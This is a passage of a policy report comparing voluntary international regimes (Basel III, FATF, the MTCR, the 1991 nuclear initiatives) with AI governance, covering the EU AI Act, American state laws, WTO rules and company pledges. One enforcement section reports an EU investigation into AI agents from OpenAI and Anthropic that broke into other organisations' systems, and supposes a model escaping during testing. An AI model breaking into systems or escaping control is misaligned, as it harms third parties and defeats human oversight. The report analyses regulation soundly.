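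Large banks may use their own models, which gives them a reason to prefer models that produce low estimates of risk. The latest package of standards, final Basel III, limits the benefit with an "output floor". Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $100 billion by the regulators' standard method but $60 billion by its own model. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, it would need $8 billion of capital by the standard method and $4.8 billion by its own model. The floor makes the bank count at least 72.5 percent of the standard figure, so it needs $5.8 billion.

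The Committee checks compliance through peer review, in which supervisors from other jurisdictions compare a member's regulations with the standards line by line and publish one of four grades. In the first full round of reviews on capital, which ended in 2016, reviewers graded 15 jurisdictions compliant and three largely compliant, according to the Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020). They assessed the other nine, all EU members at the time, as a single jurisdiction and graded them "materially non-compliant". On the 30-day liquidity standard, 16 were compliant and 11 largely compliant.

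Reviewers of the capital rules found more than 1,200 deviations from the standards, and members fixed most of them before the assessments ended. Regulators evidently cared about their grades, at least when amending a rule was enough to improve them.

Bad grades had less effect when the correction was politically harder. Reviewers objected, among other things, that EU banks could skip a capital charge on derivatives sold to ordinary companies. The EU paid no fine, kept its seat on the Committee, and preserved the exemption when it rewrote its rules in 2024. The United States was graded "largely compliant" overall, though American Banker reported that reviewers had found two of its 13 components materially non-compliant. In October 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) changed the name of the third grade from "materially non-compliant" to the milder "partially non-compliant", saying this would make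 the order of the grades clearer.

American banks have a different complaint about the grades. The ABA Banking Journal, published by their trade association, argues that reviewers could mark down the United States for technical differences even where its rules require more capital than the standards do. This is a reasonable objection to grading a text line by line, although the banks also have an interest in looser rules.

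Banks became safer by the Committee's own measures. Large international banks almost doubled their highest-quality capital between 2011 and 2019. National regulators and investors would probably have demanded much of this increase anyway after the 2008 financial crisis, so it can't all be attributed to the standards.

The record on deadlines is worse. The Committee's governing body agreed the final Basel III standards in December 2017, to start in January 2022, then deferred them by a year because of Covid-19. By 30 September 2026, almost nine years after the agreement, 47 percent of member jurisdictions had completed implementation, according to the Basel Committee. About 85 percent had the output floor and the revised credit risk rules in effect, but little more than 40 percent had the market risk rules in effect. Risk.net reported in *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*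 that, a year earlier, neither Turkey nor India had any of the revised rules in full effect.

The most important latecomer is the United States. In 2023 its regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16 percent, and a 2024 revision cut the increase for the largest banks to 9 percent. In March 2026 the regulators replaced the 2023 proposal with three new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new proposals set no deadline, and *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that banks' risk teams would struggle to get money for the work without one. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision told Congress that the rules would soon be final but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve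 Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

One government's delay gives others a reason to wait. The EU twice postponed its market risk rules, partly so that its banks would not face higher costs than American competitors. The Committee does not expect to publish the last peer review reports on the revised risk weights until 2030.

### Money laundering and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, has 40 Recommendations on stopping money laundering and terrorist financing. For example, banks should identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and governments should be able to find out who really owns a company. The Recommendations are non-binding, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them, most through regional bodies rather than as full members.

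Evaluators from other countries rate each country's laws and, separately, whether those laws work. A country with poor results normally has about a year to improve. If it doesn't, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) may put it on a public "grey list" with an action plan and deadlines. The most serious cases go on a "black list", which has included Iran and North Korea, and FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against countries on it.

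FATF does not restrict payments to grey-listed countries. The harm to these countries comes mainly from foreign banks, which have to answer to their own regulators for risky customers. A bank may ask for more paperwork, charge more, or decide that doing business with a small country isn't worth the effort.

Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Their estimate, published in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, is not an official IMF position.

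Countries on the list often have other problems, such as weak institutions or a political crisis, that would drive investors away anyway, which makes the effect of listing hard to isolate. Researchers can control for these problems, but there are dozens of candidate variables and few listings, so the answer may depend on which variables they choose. Kida and Paetzold used a machine learning method that selects the relevant controls from a large set and then estimates the effect of listing. This makes it harder to pick controls that give a convenient answer. The method can't correct for something missing from the data, such as a scandal that alarmed both FATF and investors. An effect of 7.6 percent of GDP is large enough to raise some suspicion that the estimate reflects such a factor.

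Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, points out that firms may adjust while an evaluation is still under way, so comparing flows just before and just after the announcement could instead understate the effect. Her study therefore uses a method similar to the IMF paper's to measure medium-run changes, and a separate test to detect jumps at the time of the announcement.

The threat gets governments to act, whatever its exact size. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and completed 34 action items to get off it. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than similar unlisted countries. By FATF's own count, 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its Recommendations by 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012.

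FATF has been much better at changing laws than at showing that the laws reduce crime. Its evaluators give countries lower ratings for effectiveness than for legislation. Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that the anti-money-laundering system deprives criminals of less than 0.1 percent of their proceeds and costs businesses over a hundred times the sums recovered. His figures rest on rough guesses about the size of the criminal economy and leave out crimes that the rules may have deterred, but the result would be poor even if his estimates were far off.

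Critics also object that the Recommendations burden charities, migrants and poorer countries. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and of firms that migrants use to send money home, because dropping a whole class of customer is cheaper than checking each one. Some governments have used the Recommendations as a pretext to restrict civil society groups. FATF's list has mostly contained poorer countries. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating on transparency of company ownership, but FATF did not list it. In 2024 FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on its own members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors, which should reduce the burden on the poorest countries.

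### Missiles and the 500-kilogram line

The G7 countries also created the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It is voluntary and has 35 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. Members agree to restrict exports of missiles that can carry a 500 kg payload at least 300 km. The payload is roughly the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, and the range is about the shortest that would matter in a small theatre of war.

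The threshold divides exports into two categories. Officials should apply a "strong presumption of denial" to complete systems above it (Category I) and decide case by case on components and less capable systems (Category II). Because the threshold is based on design, an engineer in an export office can work out which category a product falls into without guessing what the buyer intends to do with it.

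The regime has no inspectors. Each government issues its own licences, tells the others when it has refused one, and is expected to consult before approving a sale that another member turned down. Members have agreed on no penalty for breaches, but the United States has its own laws for punishing foreign companies that sell missile technology. In August 1993 it cut off some high-technology exports to China over missile parts for Pakistan (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *MTCR Fact Sheet*, 2020). China was not a member but had promised to follow the guidelines. The United States lifted the penalties the following year in return for a new promise.

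The Arms Control Association credits the MTCR with helping to slow or stop several programmes. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq gave up Condor II, a ballistic missile they were developing together. Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or ended missile or space rocket projects, and Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed missiles partly to improve their chances of joining. But Iran, North Korea and Pakistan went on building longer-range missiles with help from outside the regime and from each other. Export controls can raise a determined government's costs and delay it, sometimes until it loses interest. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the MTCR and how much to American pressure or shortage of money.

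The range limit has also caused disputes. A missile can fly further with a lighter warhead or at a higher altitude, so the maker's stated range doesn't settle its category. In the late 1990s France and the United Kingdom agreed to sell a cruise missile called Black Shaheen to the United Arab Emirates, and went ahead despite American objections that it exceeded the limit. Rockets that launch satellites also cause disputes, because they use much the same technology as ballistic missiles. In 1992 the United States penalised both the Russian seller and the Indian buyer of rocket engines, although India said the engines were for its space programme.

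Drones caused the most serious dispute. When the members chose the threshold, they were thinking of missiles that fly once. Large surveillance drones can also carry 500 kg for 300 km, so they fell into Category I alongside ballistic missiles. The United States tried to change this but failed because the MTCR works by consensus. In July 2020, the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km per hour as Category II.

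Ford (2020), the assistant secretary of state who dealt with the matter, defended the change in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as a responsible way to apply the guidelines. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the decision partly to a wish to sell more drones at a time when China was exporting its own, and reports critics' concern that it gave others more ways around the rules. Ford had a fair point about the technology, since a slow drone is a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon. But the United States reinterpreted a shared number on its own, and other members can now do the same for products they want to sell.

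### Nuclear cuts without inspectors

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in short-range ("tactical") nuclear weapons and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar cuts. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed the Soviet cuts for Russia and somewhat expanded them (Corin, *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*). The leaders signed no agreement and arranged no inspections.

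Bush promised to destroy all American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons (about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads) and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships and attack submarines. The Soviet Union made similar promises about ground weapons and ships. Yeltsin added that Russia would eliminate a third of its naval tactical warheads and half of those for aircraft and air defence.

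Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, describes crews at a North Dakota base taxiing their bombers away from the alert area the morning after Bush's speech. By that evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert. Koch had worked on arms control in Bush's White House, so she had inside knowledge and a reason to think well of the policy. Moscow had brought its tactical weapons back to Russia from the other Soviet republics by May 1992, and Washington completed its withdrawals by July. A treaty would still have been under negotiation by then.

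The two governments could move quickly because they were giving up weapons they no longer wanted. American generals had little use for short-range artillery shells in Europe after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that one of Moscow's chief worries was losing control of warheads in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Each side would have gained from many of its own cuts even if the other had done nothing.

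The United States reported in 2010 that its non-strategic arsenal had shrunk by about 90 percent between 1991 and 2009. But it kept warheads for naval cruise missiles in storage until after a policy review in 2010. This was consistent with Bush's promise, which required taking the missiles off ships but not destroying all of their warheads.

Russia has said that it cut its tactical arsenal by three quarters. Outsiders don't know how many weapons remained, because they don't know how many there were to begin with. Estimates for 1991 range from about 12,000 to almost 22,000, so the cut could have left anywhere from about 3,000 to about 5,500. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said that Russia did not seem to have carried out all of its promises, particularly on ground forces. Russia's foreign ministry replied that the initiatives had been goodwill gestures and not obligations.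 The United States had no inspection reports to cite and no procedure for resolving the disagreement.

### Why the results differ

| | Basel standards | FATF | MTCR | Nuclear initiatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurable terms** | Yes, ratios | Partly, since evaluators use judgement | Yes, but open to interpretation | Some fractions, with no agreed starting figures |
| **Who carries them out** | Bank supervisors with legal powers | Governments and banks, of very uneven ability | Export licensing offices | The armed forces |
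| **Peer review** | Published grades | Published ratings, then listing | Private consultation | None |
| **Control of market access** | Weak | Strong, through foreign banks | Some, through American penalties | None |
| **Cost of complying** | High for banks | High for poorer countries | Lost sales | Low |
| **Result** | Close compliance, often years late | Many new laws, little proven effect on crime | Some programmes stopped, others delayed | Fast, deep cuts, with doubts about the rest |

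Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially since several of the conditions tend to occur together. But the cases do rule out some simple explanations. Measurable terms are not enough, because the MTCR has one of the clearest numbers in arms control and its most powerful member still reinterpreted it. Peer review is not essential either, because the fastest and deepest cuts came from the nuclear initiatives, which had no peer review.

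The best explanation for that speed is that the cuts required little sacrifice from governments. They are therefore weak evidence that announcements can make governments do something they dislike. The size of the sacrifice also helps explain the Basel delays. Regulators readily corrected small deviations but hesitated over rules that would cost their largest banks money while foreign competitors waited.

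Market access seems most likely to persuade an unwilling government. Before a FATF deadline, a finance minister can tell parliament what a listing would cost, which is more persuasive than citing a poor mark from foreign supervisors. The pressure works much less well on a country whose business foreign banks can't afford to lose. It also depends on the other conditions. FATF could not list countries credibly without evaluators and some agreed criteria, and foreign banks would take a listing less seriously if their own regulators could not fine them.

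Peer review seems to work best when officials already accept the rule and have the authority to implement it. Basel reviewers were colleagues of the people they reviewed and would be reviewed in turn. They could find a missing sentence in a regulation and have it restored, but they could not make the US government finish its rules.

### How far the conditions hold for AI

Several writers have proposed similar arrangements for AI. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested that an international body should certify whether each country's regulation of civilian AI meets minimum standards. Their models included FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. Countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries and stop selling them AI inputs such as advanced chips. The same year, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a board in which technical officials would watch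 for dangers and coordinate national responses. It would be modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which is closely related to the Basel Committee.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the non-proliferation half of this tradition. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments can't stop the technology from spreading without drastic measures and would do better to strengthen society's defences. This is a serious objection to any AI agreement modelled on the MTCR, because a missile needs special alloys, engines and test ranges, while someone can copy a finished model onto a disk. It has less force against an agreement modelled on the Basel standards, which regulate the institutions that take the largest risks without restricting knowledge of banking.

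AI has no measure as well established as those in the older agreements. A bank's capital ratio comes from accounts that auditors already check. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. Governments could use it to decide which models need a closer look, as export officials do for other products with the 500 kg line. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, so a dangerous model might soon fall below the threshold. Without an agreed way to update the threshold, a large member would eventually change it alone, as the United States did with drones.

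The output floor is a more promising idea to borrow. Developers know their systems best, as banks know their loans, but they also benefit from results that show low risk. Regulators could let developers use their own safety tests but limit how far the resulting risk rating could fall below the rating from a common set of tests. Evaluators would need to express both results on one scale. Bank regulators can do this in dollars, but nobody has a comparable unit for how dangerous a model is.

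AI also has fewer capable regulators than banking. Bank supervisors can demand internal records, send in examiners and revoke licences, while most government AI institutes have no such powers and see only what developers agree to show them. Peer reviewers would also have fewer regulations to assess than in banking, where every member had detailed rules before the reviews began. Some AI laws, however, now copy terms that companies first accepted voluntarily.

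An AI agreement would have to cover fewer countries than FATF, which deals with some 200 jurisdictions because money can move through any of them. A handful of countries host nearly all frontier developers and the makers of their chips, so a small group could cover most of what matters if it included the right countries. But the two most important are the United States and China, and the FATF and Basel records suggest that large economies can ignore a bad grade. A certificate might persuade a middle-sized country that wants chips and customers to comply. It would have much less effect on the United States, which designs the chips, or on China, which is learning to make its own.

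The lesson of the nuclear initiatives for AI depends on how much a government would give up by keeping its promise. Two governments might announce matching steps that each wants anyway, such as keeping AI out of certain military systems, and carry them out within months. They would give up much more by both halting training of the most capable models, and that halt would be easier to reverse. The United States would have needed years to rebuild the artillery shells it had dismantled, but a developer can resume a paused training run the same day if it saved its progress.

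## How voluntary standards gain force through national and trade law

A term in an AI declaration can become enforceable through national rules, as the Basel standards did, without further agreement among the signatories. A legislature can reward companies for following a standard or punish them for breaking their own plans. Trade law, contracts and consumer law can also make a term enforceable.

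### A presumption of conformity

Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the EU AI Act. Its *provider*, the company that puts it on the market, must manage risks, keep records and design the product so that people can oversee it. These duties are binding but general, and the detail comes from standards.

The European Commission first asks standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC to write a standard. Their committees draft it and vote on it. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as it told the European Ombudsman during an inquiry into how open this process is. The text is then a *harmonised standard*, and providers who follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers, unless authorities have evidence to the contrary.

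A national authority can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the underlying duty, but not for ignoring the standard itself. It can also order the product off the market. A provider that ignores the standard therefore has to show compliance in some other way, which the authority may not accept. In some cases it must also pay for an outside assessment. A company that sells facial recognition, for example, must hire an independent body unless it has fully applied the harmonised standards, in which case it can assess its own product. For these reasons, most companies will probably follow the standard.

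So far providers have little to follow. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The one harmonised standard in place by then, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. Because the standard is management-based, a provider that fully complies with it may still have to show by other means that its product is accurate enough.

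The delay ended up changing the law. In July 2026 legislators adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. The main dates are now:

- **2 August 2025:** duties began for providers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties.
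- **2 December 2027:** high-risk rules begin for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, 16 months later than planned.
- **2 August 2028:** high-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is meant for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

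### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The rules on general-purpose models are more relevant to the declarations because they cover frontier developers. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then evaluate and red-team the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

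As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for these models. It relies instead on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

The code is much more specific than the Paris Call. The Paris Call includes outside evaluation "where appropriate", while signatories of the code commit to it unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. Signatories also commit to reporting serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

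Companies may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, though without the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would give. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but it would probably lead the Commission to ask whether the company has also broken the Act, for which the maximum fine is again €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission must also take commitments in the code into account when it sets a fine.

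A company's promise can become binding more directly. Suppose the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is investigating a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. The company offers to add a safeguard if the Office closes the case. Under the Omnibus, the Office can accept the offer and make it binding by decision. If the company breaks the commitment, the Office can fine it and add periodic payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, that is about €1.4 million a day. The Commission already had a similar power for models with systemic risk.

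### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to begin with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these are not enough, it can demand information or access to a model, require safety measures, fine the provider, or have the model withdrawn.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

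Euronews reported in October, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to such incidents.

The Act's text partly supports both sides. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it also requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks that may stem from a model's development. One way to reconcile these provisions is to apply the exclusion only to models that nobody can buy or use yet. A model that escaped during a test before release would then fall outside the Act. On this reading, the unenforceable Paris Call has a wider scope than the Act, because its shutdown clause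 covers "training and internal use".

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. The signatories also wanted the Commission to be able to check the answers, because the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. This will strain the AI Office, which has only 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission has not yet announced a fine.

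### American states and the company's own plan

At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. Three American states have since turned this kind of promise into a legal duty. The most detailed obligations in California and New York fall on the largest developers:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
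| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| **Threshold** | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| **Independent audit** | Not required | Not required |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
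| **Who can sue** | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general |

A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In California, a developer can be penalised for breaking its own safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. If a company's framework commits it to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and it skips the test once, the attorney general can sue. New York amended its law to follow California's more closely and takes the same approach.

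This gives companies a reason to promise less. Writing "we test models as appropriate" creates hardly any of the legal risk that comes with writing "we test every model before release." SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring the framework to cover a list of topics, including how the developer decides that a risk has become catastrophic and how it secures unreleased models. Developers must publish a materially changed framework and their reasons for the change within 30 days, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a weak framework can still be lawful.

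The required topics include how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If the Paris signatories finish their common evaluation framework, large developers in California might have to explain whether and how they use it, but they would not have to adopt it.

California has a stricter mechanism for reporting incidents. Its emergency services office may designate a federal guidance document, even an entirely voluntary one, as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. Once a developer declares that it will follow the document, it satisfies state law by following it and violates state law if it doesn't.

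The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that meets the threshold and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion in revenue, while fines under the AI Act can reach 3 percent. A public lawsuit over a skipped safety test would probably worry such a company more than the fine. An attorney general has to learn about the skipped test before suing. Illinois's audits should help with that, and so can employees, since SB 53 protects those who assess critical safety risks and report dangers. Congress could still override all three laws with a federal one.

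### When trade law makes a standard matter

The World Trade Organization (WTO) can give a voluntary standard force against governments. Under its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that regulates a product must use any relevant international standard as a basis for its rule, including one that is nearly complete. The member may depart from the standard if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. If its rule follows the standard and serves such an aim, other members must presume that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

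This mattered in a dispute between Peru and the EU over tinned fish. The EU allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as "sardines", and Peru exported a different one. Under a voluntary standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food standards body, such fish could carry the name with a qualifier, for example "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru because the EU had not based its regulation on the Codex standard, even though no government had been obliged to adopt that standard. The EU then changed its regulation.

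Only governments can bring such a case to the WTO, so a developer has to persuade one to act for it. If the losing government keeps its rule, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. This threat has weakened because the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government can block a ruling by appealing it. The EU, China and some other members have agreed on a substitute appeal procedure among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

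The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines a standard as a document from a recognised body that sets out voluntary rules, guidelines or characteristics for products, or for related production methods, for common and repeated use. A standard is international only if the body that issues it is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. ISO and IEC meet this condition. CEN and CENELEC are regional and NIST is a national agency, so their texts don't count as international standards unless an international body adopts them.

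The Appellate Body applied the test strictly in a 2012 case between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. Mexico relied on a definition from an international dolphin conservation agreement. Countries could join that agreement only if existing members agreed by consensus to invite them, so the Appellate Body held that the definition was not an international standard. It also looked for openness at every stage of a standard's development.

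The Paris Call and the Call for Control would fail this test for several reasons. National leaders are not a recognised standards body, neither text contains a technical specification, and most WTO members had no part in drafting either one. Opening a finished declaration to new signatures would not give those members a part in drafting it. The signatories could instead write a detailed test and propose it to ISO and IEC. If those bodies adopted it, governments that regulate AI products would have to take it into account, including those that never signed the declaration.

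The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers products, and it is unclear whether AI models count. A medical scanner or car with AI inside is clearly a product, and a rule on how its AI must perform would probably be a technical regulation. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, which falls under a different WTO agreement with weaker rules on standards. Downloaded model weights are somewhere in between, and WTO members have never settled whether software sent electronically is a good or a service. The EU notified its draft AI Act under the TBT Agreement in 2021, which suggests that it considered at least part of the Act covered. A duty to publish a safety framework, such as California's, is probably outside the agreement because it concerns how a company is run more than what its product is like.

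Even where the agreement applies, it does not require any government to regulate AI. It could also work against strict rules, because an exporting country might argue that a national safety test goes beyond the international standard. The regulating government would have a good answer if the standard lets each company choose its own tolerance for risk, as ISO/IEC 23894 does. Such a standard can't ensure a particular level of safety, so the government could argue that it is ineffective for that purpose.

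### Purchases, contracts and public claims

Governments can also write a standard into their purchasing contracts, though this affects only developers that want those contracts. A health ministry might require every supplier of diagnostic software to pass a named test, and cancel the contract or refuse to pay if a supplier fails. In the United States, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim of compliance to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share.

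Private buyers can use similar terms. A bank can require its AI supplier by contract to follow a standard, then sue for damages if it doesn't. People harmed by the software usually can't sue under that contract because they are not parties to it. They may be able to sue for negligence instead, and a court may treat an industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In Texas, a company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's voluntary risk management profile for generative AI.

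Laws against deception come closest to enforcing a declaration directly, because a company's claim that it keeps a voluntary promise may be false. Privacy regulation provides a precedent. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement of 2000, American companies could declare that they followed certain principles when handling Europeans' data. In January 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with 12 companies, including three American football teams, that had claimed to be certified after their certification had lapsed. The companies paid no fine but accepted orders that carry penalties if broken. The agency only had to check the dates on their certificates, which is easier than finding out how they treated anyone's data.

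Under EU consumer law, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it has advertised, if the commitment is firm and "capable of being verified" and the breach is likely to affect what consumers buy. The shutdown clause in the Paris Call is firmly worded but has no test, so a court might well find it unverifiable. An advertised promise to stop any model within ten minutes would support a much stronger case. The same rule applies to claims about the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that American AI companies accepted in September 2026.

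### Should standards bodies write the rules?

Critics object that these routes let unelected people decide what the law means. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC came from companies or consultancies. Drafting takes years of meetings, and a large developer can pay an engineer to attend them all, while a small charity usually can't. Consumer groups do take part, though a committee seat doesn't give them a veto. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, which represents consumers, with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.

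Standards can be hard to influence, and they can also be hard to access because standards bodies usually charge for copies. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

Defenders reply that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write the details. This is true of test methods. Few members of parliament could say how many attempts an evaluator should make to get past a model's safeguards, and an answer written into a statute would soon be out of date. Legislators also keep some control because they write the duties that the standard has to serve, and the Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a poor standard.

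The reply is much weaker for decisions about how much risk is acceptable. Whether a hiring tool may score women 5 percent lower than men, or how much a model may help an amateur with a pathogen, depends on what a society will tolerate. Engineers can measure both, but they have no special authority to decide either. Pouget and Zuhdi found that European standard setters don't want this job. It would be better for legislators to set the limits and for standards bodies to write the methods for testing whether systems meet them. The California and New York laws are furthest from this, because they let the regulated company choose its own limits.

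CEN and CENELEC also missed both deadlines, despite having specialists and an agreed task. As a fallback, the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" that carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Officials who answer to elected politicians would then control the text, although they would probably need many of the same experts to write it.

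## How far AI companies have kept their pledges

Most of the promises AI companies have made to governments since 2023 were not backed by law when they were made. Several research groups have tried to find out how many the companies kept, mostly by reading what the companies publish about themselves.

Scores for how well companies have kept their pledges are easy to over-interpret. For example, a company might promise to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and within a year publish a policy on such tests. To show that the company's practice changed, a researcher would need evidence beyond the policy that staff now run tests they did not run before. To show that the pledge caused the change, the researcher would also have to work out whether the company would have started the tests anyway.

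### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies' promises included red-teaming their models, protecting the weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

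*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording of the eight commitments. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and counted only information available by 31 December 2024. Two of them scored every company independently, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

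| Commitment | Example of an indicator | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | Develops tools to recognise its own content | 92% |
| Public reporting | Reports the model's limitations | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Takes steps to protect children | 55% |
| Sharing information | Shares non-public information with government | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Covers all the risks the commitments list | 35% |
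| Society's greatest challenges | Supports training for students and workers | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Includes AI systems in its bug bounty programme | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | Has a programme to detect insider threats | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives conflicting scores to Palantir, a data analysis company, for protecting weights. The text lists Palantir among the companies with no points, but the tables give it full marks. The average is 17 percent with the first score and 23 percent with the second, and is the lowest of the eight in either case.

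OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. The average across all 16 companies was 53 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. Membership may have helped, but these six companies also have large safety teams and plenty of staff to write documents.

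A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that has excellent security but says nothing about it gets the same score as a company with no security. This matters most for model weights, because a detailed account of the defences might help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each security indicator, at least one company disclosed enough to meet it without apparent harm, so the others could probably say more.

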